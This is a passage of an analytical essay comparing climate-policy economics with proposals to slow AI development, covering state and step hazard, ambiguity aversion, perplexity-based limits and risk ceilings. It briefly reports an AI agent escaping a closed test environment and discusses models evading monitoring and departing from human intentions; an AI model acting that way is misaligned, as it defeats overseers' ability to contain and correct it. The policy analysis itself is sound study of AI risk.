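Their guarantee holds however the company might learn, and for any company that is less affected by the harms than society is or gains disproportionately from the benefits. It does not cover a company that profits from the harm. The model also includes only one company, whereas several now compete to build the most capable AI, and it assumes that nobody can exceed the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it.

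Slower scaling can help even if nobody learns anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that a harmful technology can become safe over time, for instance through safety research or new institutions, and assume that this is harder at larger scales. The best policy in the extended model is still an adaptive speed limit. They do not conclude that governments should already have imposed one. Writing in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach, they judged with hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, because continued scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

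The result leaves out the ambiguity that the argument from climate to AI relies on. In both papers, the company and the regulator start with the same probability that the technology is harmful, and only the learning and the company's preferences are unknown. Someone who puts the danger at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20% could both accept the theorem and choose very different caps.

A maxmin planner could include the whole range of starting probabilities in the model set. In this model, scaling up always helps if the technology is beneficial and always does harm if it is not, so the worst starting probability for any path is the highest one in the range. The planner would set the speed limit as if that estimate were correct. If the estimate were high enough, the cap could stay at zero, and learning by doing would never begin.

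## Carbon as a stock and what a delay to AI would change

A speed limit on AI makes the same advances arrive later, while climate policy limits how much carbon dioxide people emit. The harm from carbon dioxide depends mainly on total emissions and very little on the year in which they occur, so the question of pace that divides people who study AI hardly comes up in climate policy.

### Why a tonne of carbon dioxide always counts the same way

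Carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant, meaning that its harm depends on how much has accumulated. Smog clears within days if the traffic stops, but much of the carbon dioxide released today will still be in the air centuries from now. Peak warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) gives a best estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C.

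Warming rises almost in a straight line with total carbon dioxide emissions because two effects roughly offset each other. Each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, but oceans and land absorb a smaller share of emissions as the total grows. Over the past six decades they have taken up about 56% of each year's emissions, according to the IPCC. Temperatures stop rising only when people stop emitting carbon dioxide or balance what they still emit with lasting removal, as *A scientific overview of climate change* explains.

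Peak warming is about $\kappa E$, where $E$ is total emissions and $\kappa$ is the warming per tonne, so avoiding a tonne lowers the peak by about $\kappa$. Models disagree about the size of $\kappa$, and the highest value in the likely range is about 2.3 times the lowest, but every value in that range is positive. Avoiding 100 billion tonnes, roughly two and a half years of emissions at the present rate, lowers the peak by between 0.027°C and 0.063°C. The reduction is larger in models with higher $\kappa$, which also have more warming, so the Millner–Dietz–Heal condition holds here as it does for climate sensitivity. A sceptic can use these models to argue that abatement costs more than it is worth, but not that it increases warming.

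Postponing emissions does much less than avoiding them. If people emit the same tonnes of carbon ten years later, warming peaks later but at about the same level. Delay lowers the peak only if cleaner technology eliminates some of those emissions in the meantime.

### What accumulates in AI

AI has no single counterpart to the tonne. At least four things build up as the technology develops, and they behave differently.

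| What accumulates | What makes it grow | Can people reverse it? | Effect on danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the best models | Progress in research | Only partly | Raises it |
| Systems in use | Time, even without progress | Yes, at a growing cost | Raises it |
| Published model weights | Each release or theft | No | Raises it |
| Safety knowledge | Time and effort spent on research | It can go out of date | Lowers it |

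A company can withdraw a capable model, but its researchers still know how they built it. Capability is also a level, so nobody can add up different companies' contributions as they can add up tonnes of carbon. Other things also keep changing while capability is held fixed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a leading AI company's computing power doubles every six months whether or not it does any research. After a year's pause, the company has four times as much computing power and can advance faster than it did before the pause. People call this a compute overhang.

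The number of AI systems in use would also keep growing during a pause. An advocate of slowing AI, interviewed by Tom Reed, says society is so far from fully adopting current models that there is a large "product overhang", and offers this as a reason not to fear for the economy. The overhang also means that any danger from wider use, such as dependence on systems that few people understand, could keep growing for years during a pause in training.

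Published weights are the closest match to carbon dioxide. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Once copies spread, nobody can recall them. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing AI, points out that if a model's weights were stolen and became widely available, later improvements could make that model more dangerous without another expensive training run. The stock can therefore become more harmful even if nobody adds to it. Unlike another tonne of carbon dioxide, however, another published model adds little harm if many of the same strength are already available, so the danger depends mostly on the most capable one. Better defences could also make an old model harmless, whereas carbon dioxide in the air goes on warming the planet.

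A company that withholds a model's weights can still publish them next year if the model proves safe, but it cannot take them back once it has published them.

Safety knowledge includes methods for making models pursue their developers' aims, seeing what happens inside them and testing them. It helps make both current and later models safer, but it can lose value as models change. In one of Gan's scenarios, a 12-month pause for safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if everything learned still applies to the final models, and by 44 points if only half does. Knowledge of clean energy plays a similar role in climate policy, but it doesn't go out of date in the same way.

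### State hazard and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state hazard from step hazard. State hazard grows with the time spent at a level of capability, because a system in use has more chances to do harm the longer it runs. Step hazard comes with each advance to a higher level, because training a stronger system creates something whose properties nobody yet knows.

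Hazards add up over time. If $k$ is the total step hazard of a given advance, $h$ the state hazard per month and $T$ the number of months the advance takes, the chance of catastrophe along the way is

$$P=1-e^{-(k+hT)}$$

The exponential keeps the chance below 100%, because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. Suppose that $k$ is 0.20 and $h$ is 0.01 a month. If the advance takes 12 months, the total hazard is 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32, and the chance of catastrophe is about 27%. If a government stretches the same advance over 24 months and nobody learns anything in the meantime, the hazard from the advance itself is still 0.20, but the extra year raises the total to 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44 and the chance to about 36%.

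The extra year adds 0.12 to the hazard, so the delay lowers the total only if it removes more than 0.12 elsewhere. If safety research affects step hazard alone, it must cut that hazard from 0.20 to below 0.08. Whether a year of research could do that depends on how productive the research is, which is disputed.

Gan considers several ways of slowing down, assuming that safety research achieves nothing. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75% figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as a judgement rather than an estimate. Half of the hazard is state hazard.

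A rule that limits capability research to about 8% of computing power stretches the period to 30 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes researchers work with models 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because it adds time late in the period, when the systems are most dangerous. But a complete 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, even though nobody learns anything. The company waits while its systems are weak, then uses its extra computing power to get through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance of catastrophe.

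The early pause helps only if each step of AI progress is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster progress makes each step more dangerous, the rapid catch-up could cancel the gain. So a delay can raise or lower the risk even if nothing is learned during it, depending on when it starts and how companies behave afterward.

### The case that faster growth is safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the most developed argument against slowing down. They dispute the assumption that stagnation is safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, stagnation leaves people exposed to it indefinitely, while progress can lower the danger by bringing solutions sooner and making people rich enough to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

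The 2024 text by Trammell and Aschenbrenner begins with state hazard alone. Let $A$ be the level of technology, $\delta(A)$ the yearly hazard at that level and $\dot A$ the speed of progress. Total hazard is

$$X=\int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

and the chance of surviving forever is $e^{-X}$. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves $X$. If $X$ is infinite, catastrophe is certain at any constant multiple of the current speed. If $X$ is finite, going faster reduces it. Sending the world back to 1924 might lower this year's danger, they write, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

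Nothing so far implies that technology ever becomes safe, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the hazard. When people are poor, the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so the planner spends more on safety and the hazard falls. The hazard therefore rises and then declines over time, like the environmental Kuznets curve that some economists draw for pollution. Survival is possible in their model only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion exceeds 1, and the main DICE runs use a value of 2.

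The effects are modest at ordinary levels of danger. With the present hazard set at about 0.1% a year, the simulation gives a chance of long-run survival of about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

The argument loses its force for step hazard, which they call transition risk. Suppose the hazard from new technology is proportional to $\dot A^{\zeta}$. The total hazard over a given stretch of progress is then proportional to $\dot A^{\zeta-1}$, so speed makes no difference if $\zeta$ is 1, but halving the speed halves the total if $\zeta$ is 2. In a passage of the revised paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they accept that faster growth raises this kind of risk when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

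Good policy can widen the range of $\zeta$ for which acceleration lowers total risk. Once the planner has started spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as $\zeta$ is below $1+\beta/(\gamma-1)$, where $\gamma$ is the coefficient of risk aversion and $\beta$ measures how strongly the hazard responds to sacrifices of consumption. With the simulation's values of $\gamma=1.5$ and $\beta=2$, the limit is 5. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect, because it allows one safety measure to cover many experiments at once. That is true of testing sewage for new pathogens, but not of safety equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself.

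### Objections to the case for speed

The result on state hazard applies to an acceleration of everything that affects the danger, including whatever reduces it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample, in which danger grows with technology but safety policies improve only with the calendar, so that the hazard rate is $\delta_t=A_t(1+t)^{-2}$. If technology follows the path $(1+t)^{0.5}$, total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it follows the faster path $(1+t)^{1.5}$, total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

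Racing to build more capable AI models speeds up one technology while laws, institutions and perhaps safety research continue at their old pace, which is closer to the counterexample than to the case the theorem covers. Slowing AI alone is just as unbalanced, so the theorem is not an argument against it.

The curve must also bend downward at some point. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which advanced AI runs the world without reducing existential risk, and the yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption, so faster growth increases the danger. A planner with risk aversion well above 1 would essentially never choose to have such AI.

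Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume policy is or will become optimal, and accept that bad policy could shrink or reverse the benefit of speed. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, doubted that a lack of wealth limits safety. Governments that fear conquest will build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Competing AI companies are in a similar position, and greater wealth does not obviously make any of them willing to fall behind.

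*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, another forum discussion, includes a commenter's objection that hurrying toward the peak seems reckless if risk is low now and advanced AI would make it very high before safety arrives. In the model with state hazard alone, this objection fails, because a high peak is a reason to cross it quickly and waiting below it only adds to the total risk. The objection holds if waiting lowers the peak. The commenter suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety, which would flatten the risk curve without slowing growth.

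The argument establishes that a pause carries some danger. It gives little support to the claim that faster progress in AI would be safer, because that is the unbalanced case, where step hazard may rise steeply with speed.

### Models that disagree about the sign

Supporters of delay and of speed often agree on how to weigh the risks but disagree about which hazard is larger. *Superintelligence 27*, from a reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that Bostrom thought the state risks of the world before AI were low compared with the step risk of AI itself. On that view, a delay adds little risk and gives people time to prepare. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks, such as engineered pathogens, and to raise it if the risk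 from AI is relatively low. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues for the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown, partly to give governments time to deal with loss of control.

Three models illustrate how the disagreement affects the argument from ambiguity. In each, spreading the advance over 24 months instead of 12 halves the step hazard, which could happen because people learn how to make the steps safer or because $\zeta$ is 2.

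| Model | Step hazard at full speed | State hazard per month | Chance of catastrophe, 12 months | Chance of catastrophe, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.20 | 0.01 | 27% | 29% |
| Progress is the danger | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 41% | 27% |
| Time is the danger | 0.17 | 0.03 | 41% | 55% |

If we ignore the other drawbacks of delay, a maxmin planner who considers only the mixed model and the model in which danger comes from progress will choose the delay, because it lowers the worst case from 41% to 29%. A planner who considers only the mixed model and the model in which danger comes from the passage of time will refuse it, because it raises the worst case from 41% to 55%. Both planners are equally averse to ambiguity, and each considers one moderate and one severe model. Although the two severe models predict the same danger at full speed, the planners choose differently because delay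 reduces the danger in one and increases it in the other.

If the planner considers all three models, maxmin favours the pace at which the two severe models predict equal danger. That is 12 months with this example's numbers, but other numbers could make it 8 or 30. Bewley's unanimity rule is no more helpful, because it rules out speeding up as well as slowing down, and the status quo for AI is unclear.

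The climate models all imply that avoiding a tonne of emissions helps, and they differ in $\kappa$ only over how much. Ambiguity aversion can therefore raise abatement without anyone settling which model is right, whereas for a delay to AI the planner must first decide which severe models belong in the set.

Evidence can narrow the choice somewhat. AI systems in use today have caused real but limited harm, which suggests that their state hazard is low, at least for final catastrophes. If so, a delay that starts soon would add little exposure. In Gan's scenario, a year's wait at the beginning adds less than 0.03 to the total hazard, while the last models before the end would exceed that within days. However, Bostrom now favours nearly the opposite timing under many assumptions. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today and often finds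 it best to advance quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment. In the same model, very fast and very slow safety progress both shorten the best delay, because fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and slow progress makes it nearly useless. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Damon Binder, 2021) gives a simple rule for deciding whether to delay a launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger proportion each year than the yearly hazard of waiting. If a launch today would be safe with a probability of 80%, another year must raise that probability to about 81% if the hazard is 1%, or to about 88% if it is 10%. People who disagree about the hazard can therefore disagree about the delay even when they agree on how fast safety improves.

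### Precautions that do not depend on the pace

Some precautions lower danger without changing when advances arrive, so the dispute about pace does not affect whether they raise or lower risk. Gan's example is a safety floor, which requires a company to move some computing power from customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone. If the safety research works, every later hazard falls. If it achieves nothing, advances arrive on the same dates with the same danger, and the only loss is the services that customers give up. Abatement in the climate models is similar, because its worst outcome is wasted money.

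Measures that speed up defences have the same advantage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding or slowing all research. McAleese includes this approach, called differential technological development, among the actions that should help whichever risk is larger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even a few years of it could be quite valuable if transformative AI is close.

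Protecting model weights from theft, and withholding those of the most dangerous models, limits the number of copies outside developers' control, a stock that nobody can reduce later. These measures do little to slow the leading companies, but they may slow rivals and deprive outside researchers of models to study. The case for them is therefore strong for models that could help people cause mass harm and weaker for ordinary models.

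A planner who still wants a delay can make it less risky by also reducing state hazard, for example by limiting what existing systems may do unsupervised. In the original example, cutting the state hazard from 0.01 to 0.005 a month offsets the longer exposure, since 24 months at the lower rate add the same 0.12 as 12 months at the higher one. Anything people learn in the extra year is then a net gain.

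These measures can still backfire because of how other people react. Binder's model includes governments and companies that accept more danger than is good for humanity, such as a government that fears a nuclear attack and hopes superintelligence will protect it. Suppose this government would launch a system once the chance of catastrophe falls to 10%, but humanity would do best to wait until it falls to 2%. A new safety technique that lowers the chance from 15% to 8% would lead the government to launch at once instead of waiting. Sharing safety techniques is therefore safest where something also restrains the people most eager to launch.

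## Disputed means of control

Climate policy acts on tonnes of carbon dioxide. Governments can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, charge a price for each tonne, and add one country's tonnes to another's. A target for peak warming therefore corresponds, within a margin of error, to a total amount of emissions that countries can divide among themselves. Proposals for AI involve a mixture of things, including computing power, capability scores, pauses, safety research and society's ability to absorb harm. People disagree about how to measure these and how much changing them would reduce the danger. The examples in which a precaution halves the chance of catastrophe leave out this disagreement.

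### What a regulator would have to observe

| Policy acts on | What someone must observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | Fuel burned and forests cleared | Emissions from land are harder to estimate than those from fuel |
| Computing power | Chips, data centres and what they run | Better methods get more capability from the same chips |
| Perplexity | How well a partly trained model predicts unseen text | Leaves out later training |
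| Capability scores | Test results of the finished model | Results come only after training |
| A pause | That no computing power goes into improving models | Rivals may carry on |
| Safety research | How a company uses its computing power | Hard to tell from capability research |
| A ceiling on risk | The chance of catastrophe each month | Nobody can measure it directly |
| Resilience | Many separate preparations | No common unit |

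For AI, computing power is the closest practical equivalent to a tonne of emissions. Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect large amounts of it, monitor its use, and distinguish training models from running them for customers. But the danger posed by a given amount of computing power changes as companies learn to do more with the same chips, and a limit on chips alone would miss these efficiency gains. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks such gains account for a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

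A ceiling on AI risk targets exactly what people want to limit, but inspectors can't directly measure the monthly chance of catastrophe, so the ceiling depends on the assessor's judgement. Climate regulators avoid this problem because emissions are both easy to measure and closely tied to warming.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a measure somewhere between computing power and risk. A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$. Over $N$ tokens of text that the model has not seen, its log-perplexity is

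$$\ell=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i$$

and its perplexity is $e^{\ell}$. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers also call $\ell$ the pretraining loss, because it falls during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for solving problems and completing tasks.

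*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, so tracking perplexity is key to understanding progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own scores. He wants developers to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* took up the idea as part of a wider proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal does not state where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

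The published scores cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the scores on a fixed set of data from its own codebase, so another company could not simply compute a comparable figure.

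Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports the figures he used, which combine pretraining loss with Anthropic's internal score for overall capability.

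| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) adds that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss, and that much of the 22-point gain between them came from reinforcement learning. The longer record also supports Kaplan. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

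Kaplan also thinks that companies could worsen their models' loss on purpose, at almost no cost and without weakening the models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If the model gave Z a probability of zero, its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that but might miss a subtler version. If OpenAI's scores use natural logarithms, cutting the probability of every correct token by about 14% would raise a model's log-perplexity by 0.156. The model would then look a year behind at the current rate of progress, or seven years behind at the earlier rate.

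His remaining objection is that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models train, and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on one source of capability might then increase the danger from another. This does not happen with carbon dioxide, because every tonne warms the planet equally.

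Larsen and colleagues accept most of these points but still favour the proposal. They think an incomplete limit does some good as long as it does not crowd out better ones, and that a shared standard could improve over time. They also think a reasonable outside body could fairly easily build a common set of test data. However, they consider it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for companies to reach a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. They also worry that companies under a limit would keep finding better training methods without using them. Others could steal these methods, or the methods could produce a sudden jump once the limit was lifted or broken.

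The two sides of the dispute over perplexity are closer than they appear. Pachocki also wanted other measurements, and Kaplan proposes tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. But adding measures does not provide an estimate of the harm per unit, which the IPCC has for carbon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Without such predictions, a company can meet a limit without anyone knowing how much safer the limit has made the world.

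### When the cure is uncertain

An ambiguity-averse planner responds differently to doubts about whether a precaution works than to doubts about the danger. Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang compared the two kinds of doubt for climate policy, using the smooth ambiguity model. The publisher's summary, KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), gives the best cut in emissions relative to business as usual.

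| Planner is averse to ambiguity about | Best cut in emissions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.49% |
| Climate sensitivity | 56.93% |
| Economic damage | 54.11% |
| Cost of abatement | 48.79% |

Ambiguity about cost lowers abatement because, for a planner who has already decided to abate, the worst model is the one in which abatement is expensive, and a further cut is worth least in that model. Liu also found that when a planner is averse to two ambiguities at once, their effects reinforce each other if they point the same way, as those of climate sensitivity and damage do, and offset each other if they don't. These results are numerical illustrations, but at the same degree of aversion, ambiguity about cost reduces abatement about half as much as ambiguity about sensitivity increases it, so doubts about the remedy are not trivial even in climate policy.

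Uncertainty about whether a remedy works has the same effect as uncertainty about its cost. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of catastrophe is 20%, but one model implies that a safeguard halves it and another that the safeguard does nothing. The catastrophe costs 100 and the safeguard costs 4. The expected loss from doing nothing is 20 under both models. With the safeguard, it is 14 if the safeguard works and 24 if it doesn't. In Ellsberg's terms, inaction is the urn with known odds and the safeguard is the urn with unknown odds. A planner who gives the two models equal weight adopts the safeguard, because its average expected loss is 19 rather than 20. A maxmin planner compares only the worst cases, 24 and 20, and does not adopt it.

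In practice, both the danger and the effectiveness of the precaution are uncertain, so the decision depends on whether the precaution fails in the models where the danger is greatest. Suppose the precaution cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10% under one model, but under a worse model the chance is 50% whatever anyone does.

| | Treatable model | Untreatable model | Average | Worst model |
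|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | −20 | −50 | −35 | −50 |
| Precaution | −14 | −54 | −34 | −54 |

With equal weights, the planner adopts the precaution (−34 against −35), but under maxmin the planner rejects it (−54 against −50). Under the smooth rule, with the same $\phi$ as before, the planner rejects the precaution once $\theta$ exceeds about 0.012, a tenth of the aversion that led the planner to adopt it in the example with models S and D. This threshold is low partly because the margin is only one unit, but the direction of aversion's effect does not depend on the margin. The Millner–Dietz–Heal condition fails because the precaution does least good where outcomes are worst.

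For AI, the untreatable model can arise in several ordinary ways, so it need not be contrived. A limit on perplexity would do nothing if the danger came from reinforcement learning. A national pause would do little if rivals abroad were close behind and reckless. Safety research may not work on systems far more capable than those it began with, and such systems are also the most dangerous. In each case, the feature that makes the remedy fail could also make the danger greater.

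A planner can sometimes avoid the problem by combining measures. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and the danger comes from either pretraining or reinforcement learning. Limiting one stage costs 4 and halves the danger if that stage is the source, but otherwise doesn't reduce it.

| | Danger from pretraining | Danger from reinforcement learning | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | −20 | −20 | −20 |
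| Limit on pretraining | −14 | −24 | −24 |
| Limit on reinforcement learning | −24 | −14 | −24 |
| Both limits | −18 | −18 | −18 |

A maxmin planner rejects either limit alone but adopts both together, because the loss with both is 18 whichever model is right. This is a better argument for Kaplan's list of measures than the complaint that perplexity is incomplete. However, the costs add up, so the planner would reject the pair too if each limit cost 6 units, and no combination helps against a danger that none of its measures can reduce.

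### Lowering the chance of a loss or its size

Economists distinguish self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. Not smoking indoors makes a house fire less likely, and a sprinkler limits the damage. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-Protection* (David Alary, Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich, *Economic Journal*, 2013) gives conditions under which ambiguity aversion raises self-insurance and lowers self-protection.

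In the simplest case, a risk-averse person with wealth $w$ follows the smooth rule and loses either $L$ or nothing. The probability of the loss is $p_m$ under model $m$, and $L$ is the same under every model. Ambiguity aversion then always raises the amount the person would pay for a slightly smaller $L$. It lowers the amount they would pay for a slightly smaller probability of loss if the reduction is the same number of percentage points under every model.

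The reason lies in what the money is worth. A payment hurts more after the loss than without it, because the person is then poorer. The expected sacrifice from paying one more unit is

$$p_m\,u'(w-L)+(1-p_m)\,u'(w)$$

which is larger under models with a higher $p_m$. A drop of one percentage point is worth the same, $0.01\,[u(w)-u(w-L)]$, whichever model is right. So when aversion shifts weight toward the pessimistic models, the cost of self-protection rises and its benefit stays put. A reduction in $L$ matters only if the loss happens, so its benefit rises with $p_m$, and it rises faster than the cost.

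With more than two outcomes, they assume that the chance of one state is unknown but the relative odds of all the others are known. Ambiguity aversion then raises spending on self-insurance if the ambiguous state is worse than the average of the others and the spending is worth more in it.

A numerical example shows how much the condition about percentage points matters. Suppose utility is the square root of wealth, wealth is 100, the loss is 64, and the chance of the loss is 10% under one model and 50% under the other, with the two models weighted equally.

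| Precaution | Most that an expected-utility planner would pay | Most that a maxmin planner would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chance by 10 points under both models | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Halves the chance under both models | 10.5 | 15.9 |
| Halves the loss | 12.2 | 19.0 |

A precaution that removes a fixed share of the danger behaves like self-insurance, because it removes more percentage points in models where the danger is greater. For AI, the important question is therefore how a precaution's effect varies across models of the risk. Whether it reduces the chance or the size of the harm is a useful first guide.

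A pause works by lowering the probability of catastrophe. If a year of safety research removes a given share of all later danger, ambiguity aversion favours the pause. If it removes about the same few percentage points whatever the initial danger, aversion has little effect or counts against the pause. If it achieves least with the most dangerous systems, the planner faces the untreatable case again. If the cost falls on later income, which a final catastrophe would destroy anyway, aversion favours even a reduction of a few points. Treich found in 2010 that ambiguity aversion raises the value people place on reducing a risk of death, for much the same reason.

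Resilience reduces the size of the harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Examples include backup power for hospitals, quick repair of vulnerable software and early detection of new pathogens. Such preparations fit the self-insurance result well. They are worth more when harm is more likely, so a planner who is unsure of the odds can still rank the options. They don't require agreement on a measure of capability, and a country that prepares its own hospitals benefits even if no rival does the same.

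This argument for resilience is stronger than the one ambiguity aversion gives for most limits on AI development, but it covers only harm that people can recover from. If the harm is permanent in the most pessimistic models, resilience helps least under those models, and ambiguity aversion counts against it. A planner who worries about both kinds of harm has reason to judge resilience and prevention separately, since the models that justify one may not justify the other.

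### Rivals

Competition makes every measure that acts on AI development less reliable. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. The company said the pause hurt its competitive position, and it argues for shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

Suppose three companies each contribute a hazard of 0.10 over some period. The total of 0.30 gives a chance of catastrophe of about 26%. If one company halves its hazard, the chance falls to about 22%, and if all three do, it falls to about 14%. But if one company's restraint encourages the other two to hurry, and each of their hazards rises by a quarter, the total returns to 0.30 and the chance of catastrophe is no lower than before. If their hazards rise by more than a quarter, the restraint increases the chance of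 catastrophe.

A country that cuts its emissions alone faces a milder form of this problem. Its lower demand for fuel can reduce prices elsewhere, so other countries burn some of what it saved. Usually part of the cut remains, and observers can look for the offsetting increase in trade and fuel statistics. Nobody has a good estimate of how AI companies respond to a rival's restraint, and fierce rivalry could both increase the danger and make unilateral restraint less useful. When the two are linked in this way, ambiguity aversion weakens the case for acting alone, but it strengthens the case for agreements that bind every company, provided that outsiders can verify compliance.

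### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Gan works out what a regulator could promise when a rival is close and nobody knows how well safety research works. A company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge $S$, and the monthly hazard of catastrophe is

$$\lambda=\big[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\big]\,e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is the capability of the best model and $\dot F$ is its rate of increase. The first term in the brackets is state hazard, the second is step hazard, and the factor $e^{-S}$ is the protection from safety knowledge. Raising $S$ by about 0.69 halves the hazard.

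The regulator makes two promises. The first is a risk ceiling, which in the scenario limits the monthly hazard to 0.0492 for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The second is a development deadline, which requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Gan takes the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader halted. The deadline applies to every milestone because a rival could overtake the leader at any of them.

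Both promises depend on safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. The parameter $a$ measures this productivity, and $a=1$ is the value that fits the scenario's assumptions.

1. Without any protection, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge must therefore reach at least $\ln 57\approx 4.05$, or about 5.8 halvings.
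2. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, knowledge would grow by at most about $0.236\,a$ a month.
3. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, so there are at most 30 months in which to learn.
4. The two promises are compatible only if $0.236\,a\times 30\ge 4.05$, which gives $a\ge 0.57$.

No policy can avoid this minimum, because it assumes the fastest possible learning for the whole period. It is also too generous, since a company that devotes everything to safety never develops the final model. Gan therefore constructs a policy that keeps both promises if $a$ is at least 0.69. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the full-speed path of capability research with 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety. Every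 milestone arrives exactly a year late. Gan leaves open whether any policy works when $a$ is between 0.57 and 0.69.

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services and receive nothing until month 30. The chance of catastrophe is 8% only because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the 30 months. If it stayed at the ceiling throughout, the chance would be 77%.

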